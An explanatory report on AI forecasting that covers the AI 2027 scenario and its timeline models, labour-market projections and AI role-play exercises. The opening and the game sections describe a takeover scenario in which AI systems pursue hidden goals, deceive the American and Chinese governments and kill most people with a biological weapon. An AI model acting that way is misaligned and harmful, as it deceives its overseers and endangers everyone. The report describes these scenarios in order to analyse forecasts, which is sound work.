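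If the committee votes to carry on, the AI systems design their successors to serve the systems' own goals, and they spread through the company and the government. Robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese governments then agree on a treaty that relies on jointly designed AI, not realising that the systems on both sides share an interest in deceiving them. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

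If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and uses its few months' lead to make its systems trustworthy. The rest of the story, including the treaty, is similar, except that the American AI actually serves human goals.

### Why there are two endings

The authors considered the race ending more likely. They wrote the other to show what success would require, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

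For the second ending, the team spent some time trying to write a version in which people solved the safety problem even if that took much longer than two or three months. They couldn't find realistic political events that would allow such a long delay. The published slowdown therefore relies on luck, since OpenBrain cannot be confident that its improvements have worked. An advantage of writing forwards is that the team had to work out who would agree to what, and when, whereas a table of outcomes can list "high safety" without explaining how it comes about.

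The AI 2027 team published another scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, in 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it recommends a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China, so that superintelligence arrives over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Unlike AI 2027, which describes what the team expected, the new scenario starts from the future they want, much like other groups' backcasting exercises.

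### How much the shape of the curve matters

Much of the criticism concerns the timelines model, which relied on METR's time horizon. To turn a horizon into a date for automated coding, a forecaster has to decide what task length is enough and whether the horizon will double faster over time. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, concedes in its August 2026 update that both choices are weak points. It is unclear whether any finite task length would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, which leads to vastly different dates.

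A rough calculation shows how much depends on these choices. Take METR's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, published in May 2026, and suppose that the next doubling takes four months:

| Task length needed to automate coding | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | June 2028 |
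| No finite length is enough | Never | September 2029 |

In the last column the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the curve gives a date for meeting any requirement, even an impossible one. A modeller who assumes this curve has largely decided the result before looking at any data.

The graph that the team shared to show the horizon's expected path also contained an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model itself. Growth was therefore about a third slower than forecast or slightly faster, depending on which curve is used.

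That central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from 3.1 hours, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months, or once every six weeks. In a later model by the same team, a path that matches the story's speed reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, so a horizon on schedule in one model can be far behind in the other.

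The authors replied by adding two more ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second now has the most weight. It is also simple enough to work through. If u is the speed-up today, U the speed-up at which AI has in effect taken over coding, and d the time in which the excess over 1 doubles, the wait is:

wait = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

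Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. The result is sensitive to u. If AI makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, the wait is 33 months. At 1.04 times, his rough lower bound, it is more than 44 months.

Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates. The agreement should persuade others less than it persuades him, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified speed-up model before he chose his inputs for it.

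### Whether AI research can feed on itself

The jump from automated coding to superintelligence in a year depends on AI speeding up research as a whole. Besides coding, researchers choose what to try, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.6. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Critics of a fast takeoff expect the other steps to hold research back, above all because computing power for experiments is limited.

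AI 2027 accepts the point for today's systems. In the story, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, the scenario's authors concluded that research as a whole had sped up much less. They think the limit will weaken later, as AI takes over the other tasks too, including judging which experiments are worth running.

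The evidence on present speed-ups from AI is poor. One METR trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. A later METR study found that it made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its employees in April 2026, their average estimate was a fourfold speed-up, but self-reports have been too high before, and employees of an AI company have reasons to overestimate. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is better evidence for AI 2027's story, although outsiders can't check it.

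Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree about how long the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would take. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. They have since made the model more realistic by including the time needed to train each new system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still omits AI's help in designing and producing chips, and including it would make takeoffs faster.

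FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast, disagreed with the other forecasters even about the first step in the chain. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the others did. Readers who saw only the story could easily have missed this disagreement.

### Ten likely steps and an unlikely story

Detail makes a story easier to believe even as it lowers the probability. With ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is:

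0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

So a reader who finds every step convincing should still give the whole story only about a one in ten chance of coming true. AI 2027 has many more than ten steps, and some were unlikely on their own. Lifland recalls that the team gave the specific goals it wrote for its AI systems a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also says the team wrote a story partly because readers find one more pressing and real than an abstract argument. Experiments can test whether vivid detail distorts people's judgement, but the risk is clear when a skilled writer has polished the text to make it feel pressing and real.

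By the same arithmetic, the story's general direction is much more likely to be right than the whole story. If the ten steps are independent, the chance that at least seven of them happen is about 88%. Many steps can also fail without changing the outcome. In the 2021 story, AI assistants grew out of systems trained to play Diplomacy. In reality, developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research, and the assistants still arrived when the story said they would. In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. If the memo went to a different newspaper or leaked a month later, the exact story would be false, but that wouldn't affect its argument.

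Some steps can't be replaced, however, and their probabilities do have to be multiplied. The race ending needs AI to automate coding soon, the feedback from AI into AI research to be strong, the systems to acquire dangerous goals, and people to keep going despite the warnings. If each of these four had an 80% chance given the ones before, there would be a 41% chance of all four happening. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. The dispute is about these few steps, which everything else depends on, so it makes little sense to attack AI 2027 for its bioweapon or to defend it by saying that details never matter.

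*Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025), a commentary on the scenario, points out that concrete claims have the advantage of being easy to test afterwards, though they are harder to get right. At least one sceptic has made testable predictions too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blogger who thinks the scenario is far off predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The blogger will be able to meet the challenge Kokotajlo set his future critics in 2021, which was to show what they themselves had written at the time.

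### The authors' own grades

In February 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that it is changing as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. One simple way to calculate the pace is to divide the time a quantity took to reach some level in the story by the time it took in reality. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, six months after publication, so the pace by this measure was about a third.

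| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months, in the authors' estimate |

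The authors averaged over categories of prediction and found that reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%. They sensibly preferred the lower figure, though it was less flattering to their forecast, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which is a weaker measure of progress than what AI can do with it.

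AI 2027's takeoff lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to about the middle of 2029. The AI 2027 team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026, and their August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. They calculate that AI would take over coding in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%.

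Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions the team graded. For the August update, it dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of its clearest misses. It also dropped some predictions about computing power that had been mostly on pace, so the net effect is hard to tell. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current speed of AI progress, but less so if readers take the result as a grade for the whole forecast.

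The measured pace for research speed-up is low partly because the starting point was wrong. The team now thinks that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed when it wrote the story, and a single pace figure doesn't show that error separately.

Predictions without numbers are harder to grade. The authors consider their account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. They consider mid-2026 more of a miss. In the story, China has by then merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, but they see no sign of this. They also predicted that the leading company would be secure against major criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is. The story was closer on how far Chinese models trail American ones, which it puts at about six months. One analysis they cite puts the gap at about seven.

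AI 2027 missed how narrow the gap between American companies would be, and this error matters more than its one line in the table suggests. The slowdown ending depends on OpenBrain having time to spare, so changing the seemingly minor detail of its lead would change the story. If several rivals are within two months of it, a vote by its committee would mostly decide which company came first.

### Outside checks and revised dates

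The authors graded their own predictions, and they publish their errors more readily than most forecasters do. But they chose the measures, estimated many of the values and decided what counted as close enough. The largest error in the August grading was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The authors responded that AI is clearly more prominent than it was a year earlier and that they may have picked the wrong survey. They may be right, but an independent grader would be slower to excuse the error.

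Independent checks of AI 2027 are much less thorough than Spicer's count for the 2021 story. A reader of the February grading objected that the authors estimate the leader's advantage without saying which company leads, and that "frequently updated" models could mean almost anything. In an assessment posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro put the pace in March 2026 at 70%, within a range of 60–80%, but it reached that figure by adjusting the authors' own 65%, so the estimate is hardly independent. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders routinely test influential AI forecasts, as is done with economic and climate models, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with results.

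Even honest outside graders would have difficulty judging the story from measurable results alone. Epoch AI notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but very different dates for human-level AI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about it. Measurable progress at 75% of the predicted pace therefore supports the story only if that progress leads to the outcomes AI 2027 predicts.

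The AI 2027 authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. At publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028 and the story had it in early 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and brought Lifland's forward by a similar amount. The August update moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts that month, thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%.

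Many readers will also miss that the latest dates are for AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The team decided in August to forecast on this basis, which only some of the forecasters had been doing until then. An official who wants to know when AI will actually automate coding has to add an estimate of how much governments and companies will delay it, which depends partly on the official's own decisions.

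## Projecting jobs, adoption and social change

Even if the dates in AI 2027 are right, a labour ministry still has to estimate how AI will spread, because a capable model changes little until people use it. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses legal research to illustrate three stages. A new language model is an invention, a research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool across the business is diffusion. Most of the effect on lawyers' jobs and fees comes during diffusion, which can take many years.

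### What has to happen before a job changes

The tool must first be reliable enough to save time, and that depends on how easily someone can catch its mistakes. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer an hour to write. With AI, she spends five minutes on instructions and 15 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in five is so bad that she has to write the memo herself. Her average time is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 minutes, so the tool saves her 28 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes because she has to read every case the draft cites, the average is 62 minutes, which is longer than writing the memo without AI. This is one reason programmers, who can run a test to see whether code works, took up AI sooner than people in most other professions.

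*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held in December 2025. The price of using some frontier models had fallen by over 99%, but participants thought unclear regulation, compliance work, organisational inertia and distrust were still holding adoption back. A law firm, for instance, needs to know who is liable for an AI's mistake in a memo. Complicated rules can also favour the largest firms, which can afford to comply with them.

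When a firm does reorganise work around AI, the effect on employees depends on which tasks it automates, and a count of jobs "exposed" to AI doesn't show this. Barhoumi and colleagues give the example of taxi drivers, who once had to know a city's streets. Satellite navigation took over that expert task, so more people could do the job and wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software instead takes over the routine part of a job. The remaining work needs more expertise, so it pays better but employs fewer people.

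Customers and voters also affect adoption. GO-Science cites a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated as better. If many people lose their jobs, they may vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI, and the new restrictions would then affect every firm that has not yet adopted it.

### How the UK scenarios fill in these steps

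GO-Science's 2026 scenarios compare the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies:

| Scenario | Pace of adoption | Firms that have adopted AI by 2030 | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion | Modest uplift |
| Open Frontier | The internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority | Considerable uplift |
| Augmented Growth | Smartphones in the 2010s | Around half | Boom |
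| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | The majority | Lower growth |
| Take-Off | Unprecedented | Most | Rapid, with gains going mainly to the rich |

These comparisons are imprecise because GO-Science doesn't specify a measure or starting date, so two officials could read "the pace of smartphones" quite differently. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1920, a rise of a little over two percentage points a year. Smartphone ownership among American adults rose about four times as fast, from 35% in 2011 to 77% in 2016. But people can buy a phone quickly, while factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors.

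Two of GO-Science's scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have equally capable AI, but the first ends in a boom and the second in weak growth. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. Wages rise and workers spend more, which also benefits builders and restaurants. GO-Science thinks the economy could then grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, which is roughly the growth rate of the early 2000s.

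Whether firms expand or cut staff depends partly on their customers. If AI multiplies output per worker by g, and firms pass the whole saving on in lower prices, employment changes by a factor of:

g^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If accountants become 1.5 times as productive and ε is 0.5, employment falls by 18%, because few people want much more accountancy when its price drops. If ε is 1.5, employment rises by 22%, so the same technology can destroy jobs in one trade and create them in another.

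In Transformation Economy, most firms replace staff, and the lost wages reduce spending across the economy. For example, a British firm might replace 100 people earning £40,000 each with an American AI service costing £1 million a year. If half of them find new jobs at £30,000, their total wages fall from £4 million to £1.5 million, while the firm's profit rises by £3 million. Wages and profit combined rise by £500,000, but if the firm's owners live abroad or save the money, British shops lose up to £2.5 million in sales.

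The weak growth therefore depends heavily on who receives the profits and what they do with them. In Take-Off, unemployment is even higher, but growth is rapid because the rich spend freely and investors put large sums into AI infrastructure in the UK. The weak growth also depends on GO-Science's decision to leave out British government action. Anyone who reads the scenario as a forecast is assuming that nobody would try the usual responses to a fall in demand, which are tax cuts, public spending or lower interest rates.

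The speed is also questionable. AI reaches this level in 2029, and by 2030 unemployment is as high as in a recession. For that to happen, thousands of firms would have to buy systems, settle questions of liability and redesign jobs within a year or two.

GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely adopted, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. This is reasonable as a tendency, but an annex lists other conditions for the high-adoption scenarios. AI must be much cheaper than the people it replaces, investment in computing power must accelerate, the UK must keep access to foreign models, and neither regulation nor public backlash can hinder adoption. The more uncertain these conditions are, the stronger the case for adding a scenario with very capable AI and low adoption.

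The IMF workshop avoided the assumption by holding capability fixed. Its roughly 50 participants took as given that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s, then compared slow, uneven diffusion with "runaway" diffusion. They expected faster diffusion to raise global growth, but British growth is weaker in GO-Science's highest-adoption scenario than in its Augmented Growth scenario. These can both be true because AI profits that leave the UK still count as growth elsewhere.

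### Korinek's race between automation and capital

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has supplied some of the probabilities and equations that GO-Science does not give. His *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) sets out three scenarios for economic policymakers. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers move into better jobs, as they have on average since the Industrial Revolution. In the other two, AI gradually learns to do all human work, over 20 years in one and five in the other. He gave each scenario a probability above 10%. In JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, slides from October 2024, he kept those probabilities but shortened the fastest scenario to three to five years.

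The scenarios are based on a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by complexity, ideally measured by the computing power a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, and the threshold rises over time. Some tasks will always remain for people if human tasks have no maximum complexity, but if they have one because the brain is finite, machines eventually reach it.

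Tasks in the model are complements, meaning that extra output from one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. A simplified case shows what follows. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines) and L the amount of labour, in units where one of either does the same amount of an automated task. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is:

Y = 1 / [a²/K + (1 − a)²/L]

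This holds until a reaches K / (K + L). Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some compete directly with machines and earn no more than a machine does. With nine units of capital and one of labour, that happens when machines can do 90% of tasks:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 99% |
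| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Wages rise at first because workers concentrate on the tasks only they can do, and then fall well before machines can do everything. More capital can raise them again. If capital grows to 19 units while automation stays at 90%, the wage goes back up to 3.6, but it drops to 1 again if automation then reaches 95%. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

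In their simulations, wages rise indefinitely under business as usual. In the two scenarios that reach full automation, output grows up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks still to be automated, and wages fall but later recover as capital accumulates. Wages can therefore fall even if full automation never comes, as Korinek stresses in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Because the economy grows much richer while wages fall, a government could in principle compensate workers. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these "nostalgic" jobs would keep wages up.

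The model is good at showing which assumptions decide the result, but it gives little information about dates. It assumes an efficient economy, and Korinek lists regulation, organisational friction and chip shortages among the factors that could slow the process. He also co-organised the IMF workshop and is among the experts GO-Science thanks for reviewing or advising on its 2026 set, so the three exercises are not independent support for one another.

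### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think those frictions will set the pace, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" in their sense. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, highlights their complaint that both utopians and pessimists tend to treat AI as if it were a separate species.

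They argue in part that laboratory results are a poor guide to usefulness. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues more generally that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

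Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of electrification. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained little. The gains came decades later, when owners put a small motor on each machine and laid out the factory to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings, new skills and new management. They expect a similar reorganisation with AI, after which many jobs will consist of specifying, supervising and checking what AI systems do.

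In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. A gradual start does not imply continuity, but this objection leaves the economic argument about timing largely intact. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post comparing the essay with AI 2027, examines the assumptions behind a slow timeline and asks whether developers can build AGI without long experience of the outside world. If they can, capability could get far ahead of diffusion. AI companies also face fewer obstacles to adoption than a hospital does, because they can use their own systems for research without persuading a regulator or a customer.

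Perhaps the most important disagreement is over whether existing organisations have to change or new ones can replace them. An established insurer might need ten years to reorganise, while a new one that starts with AI and 20 employees would not need to. GO-Science expects firms like this to outcompete slow adopters. That seems plausible for software and online services, but much less so for hospitals, schools and courts, where a newcomer needs licences and public trust. In those sectors, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument for the years to 2030.

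### Two projections that people still quote

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. By this they meant that computers could technically take over those jobs, perhaps within a decade or two. They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs computers would actually take over, but newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of jobs would disappear.

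They and other researchers judged 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a program on those judgements, using nine characteristics of each job, such as the originality or manual dexterity it required, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70%. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, taking into account that people with the same job title do different tasks, and got 9%.

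American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls ten years after the study, which refutes the newspaper version of its claim but not the original. The study's ranking of occupations is easier to fault. Frey and Osborne gave lorry drivers a 79% probability of automation, and writers and application developers about 4%. Since GPT-4, AI has advanced much faster at writing and programming than at driving lorries. An education ministry that used this ranking to choose which courses to expand would have directed students towards writing and programming, some of the first work that language models learned to do.

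Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years end in late 2026. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year and that radiologists were among the best-paid doctors. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

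Someone could have correctly predicted the progress of image recognition and still been badly wrong about radiologists' jobs, because several of the steps between the two can fail at once. Regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but most looked for only one or a few conditions, and many did worse at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Insurers and hospitals still wanted a doctor to take responsibility. Radiologists also spend much of their time talking to patients and colleagues, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors order more of them.

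### What the evidence of 2026 shows

In July 2026, 22% of American firms surveyed by the US Census Bureau said they used AI in some part of the business, up from 18% eight months earlier. An older question covered only the production of goods and services and gave lower figures, so a chart that combines the two will show a false jump. Extending the recent rise to mid-2030 gives 46% of firms if it follows a straight line, 56% if it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, and 73% if it keeps growing by the same percentage. That range includes both the "around half" of firms in Augmented Growth and the clear majority in Transformation Economy, and eight months of data are not enough to distinguish between them.

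It is also hard to tell from such surveys how deeply firms use AI, since a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. GO-Science reports that about one in four British firms use AI and that under a third of employees at those firms do so. Consumers have adopted AI faster. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release and 800 million by October 2025. There are also signs that people are starting to trust AI systems with more responsibility. The UK's AI Security Institute examined connectors that let AI systems use outside tools. It found that from December 2024 to July 2025, new finance connectors increasingly let the systems make trades and transfers, while earlier ones had mostly let them read data.

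The best-known evidence on jobs comes from three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In August 2026 they reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 5%, for example, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 15%.

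Economists disagree about whether AI caused the slowdown in hiring for entry-level and exposed jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back at about the time ChatGPT came out. In the first version of its study, in 2025, the Stanford team compared workers within the same company. This accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not fully for shocks that hit one kind of work everywhere, such as a general retreat from hiring junior programmers. According to GO-Science, hiring has slowed more for entry-level and exposed jobs, but robust evidence linking this to AI is limited.

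A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026. It reports that personnel managers see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and decisions not to hire. This would explain why young people suffer first, since a firm that stops hiring can still keep the older workers it already employs. Participants in the IMF workshop described the same pattern in their slow-diffusion scenario, where licences, unions and politics protect older workers. The scenario seems to match what is happening, but they met after the first Stanford study, so the match is little evidence of foresight.

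AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but it has not yet caused mass unemployment. Both findings fit Slow Burn, where most job losses are among junior staff. They also fit the early years of Transformation Economy, where the large losses don't begin until 2029.

### What the scenarios tend to leave out

In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, unemployment is stable, but lower-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding, and many people can no longer do their work when the AI fails. The story mentions these effects but GO-Science doesn't score them, so a department that takes only the six scores into a workshop will miss them. GO-Science advises officials who care about job satisfaction, job quality, loneliness, inequality or education to develop those subjects themselves.

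Loneliness is one effect that doesn't follow from the main scores. Slow Burn has the lowest possible score for adoption, yet many young people in it depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. The score is low largely because organisations restrict what AI may do, which hardly affects what teenagers do on their phones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the popularity of companions surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation that many had thought imminent had not happened. They argue that social effects depend on how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. If so, asking teachers, parents and doctors what they are already seeing would help more than adding a seventh score for loneliness.

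Public opposition appears in most of the UK stories but has little effect on how they unfold. Transformation Economy has large protests, populist parties campaigning against AI and voters for whom AI is the decisive issue, yet adoption still gets the top score. GO-Science says that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it leads governments to intervene. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* warns that many people underestimate resistance to AI. If a government lost an election over AI in 2028, schools and hospitals could have to stop using AI within months, and none of the five UK scenarios shows what would happen next.

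## Learning from role-play and crisis exercises

If a government won power by promising to restrict AI, companies, courts and foreign rivals would react to it and then to one another. A scenario writer has to invent all of these moves, but in a role-play exercise different people make them, and nobody knows everything the others want or plan. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think. Other players can suggest some of those things.

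AI 2027 includes a scene in which an American committee votes on whether to slow down AI development. Someone playing a committee member in an exercise would have to vote without knowing China's next move or the AI's hidden goals, both of which were already known when the scene was written.

### How an exercise runs

Organisers first give each player or team a role with aims and resources, and may also hand out private information. In the game run by the AI 2027 team, one person plays the AI systems and draws their goals at random. The goals may match what people want, conflict with it or do some of both, so the other players have to decide how far to trust systems whose goals they can't see.

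The game then proceeds in turns, each representing days, months or years. Players negotiate and choose their actions, and a referee decides what happens. Suppose the Chinese team tries to steal the leading American model. A referee with fixed rules might give the theft a 30% chance of success and roll dice. A referee who relies on judgement might ask how the thieves would get in, think for a minute and announce the result. Referees who use judgement can better handle plans that the rules don't cover, but the outcome then depends on one person's quick decision and view of the world, which some players have found frustrating.

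When everyone discusses the game afterwards, players can finally say what they were trying to do and what they thought their opponents were doing. This is often how they discover that a supposed threat was a misunderstanding.

The main AI exercises give their players very different amounts of freedom:

| Exercise | Participants | What determines the next situation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Teams playing rival governments and AI developers | The teams' moves and the referee's rulings |
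| The AI 2027 authors' game | Players acting as governments, companies, the AI safety community and the AI itself | The players' moves and the referee's rulings |
| RAND's "Day After" exercises | Usually one group, often playing a single American committee | A script written beforehand |
| The Canadian workshop | Officials, researchers and industry representatives | Prepared scenarios, which groups discussed |

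### Races and agreements

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers turned it into a more structured game the following year. Teams play states such as the United States and China, or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. The project now has five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game, according to its page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

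The designers had held 30 events by the end of 2019. They hoped the game would show plausible futures and reveal which decisions mattered most. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), their first published account, also lists raising awareness and promoting shared visions of beneficial AI among the game's benefits. Those are reasonable aims for teaching, but they make the game a less neutral source of evidence, because an organiser who wants players to leave worried about AI races will probably design a game in which races go badly.

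The lead facilitators later ran 43 more games over four years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe the recurring patterns in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Races between the teams were destabilising, and the interests of companies and their governments often diverged. Teams reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose a lead built over several turns if a rival stole its model. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that international cooperation is crucial for preventing catastrophe.

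It isn't hard to see why agreements would fail. Suppose a joint pause in AI development is worth 3 to each side. A side that secretly carries on gets 5 if it succeeds and 0 if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. Cheating is then worth:

5 × (1 − q)

This is more than 3 whenever q is below 40%, so both sides have a reason to cheat if inspections are weak, and each knows that the other does too. Players who have never seen this calculation can learn the same thing by signing an agreement and watching it collapse two turns later.

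Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw these lessons from the facilitators' experience, and people who have watched dozens of games will remember the dramatic ones best. The findings are therefore useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but much weaker as evidence of how often they would happen.

AI 2027 says that about 25 exercises using its own game, along with comments from more than 100 people, informed its story. Two later games show how much the starting assumptions matter. One assumed an American government far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expected in reality. That government led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China had the worried and competent government, American companies and the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

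One plausible explanation is that China has less leverage over the leading developers, most of which are American. If so, a worried government in Washington could do much more than one in Beijing. The idea is useful, but it needs checking by other means, because the two games had different players and a referee decided how much leverage each side had. The first game also doesn't show that a long pause is realistic, because it started with a government that already wanted one and so avoided the political obstacles that the authors couldn't get past when writing AI 2027.

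Other groups have adapted the AI 2027 game for their own purposes. Animal-welfare campaigners, for instance, ran it once unchanged to learn the rules, then wrote a new opening about farming and food. Players worked through it in four rounds over three hours.

### One committee facing a crisis

RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his first scenarios, runs "Day After" exercises in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. Many groups play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. An expert briefs the participants on an emergency set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reassess their first response, and some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

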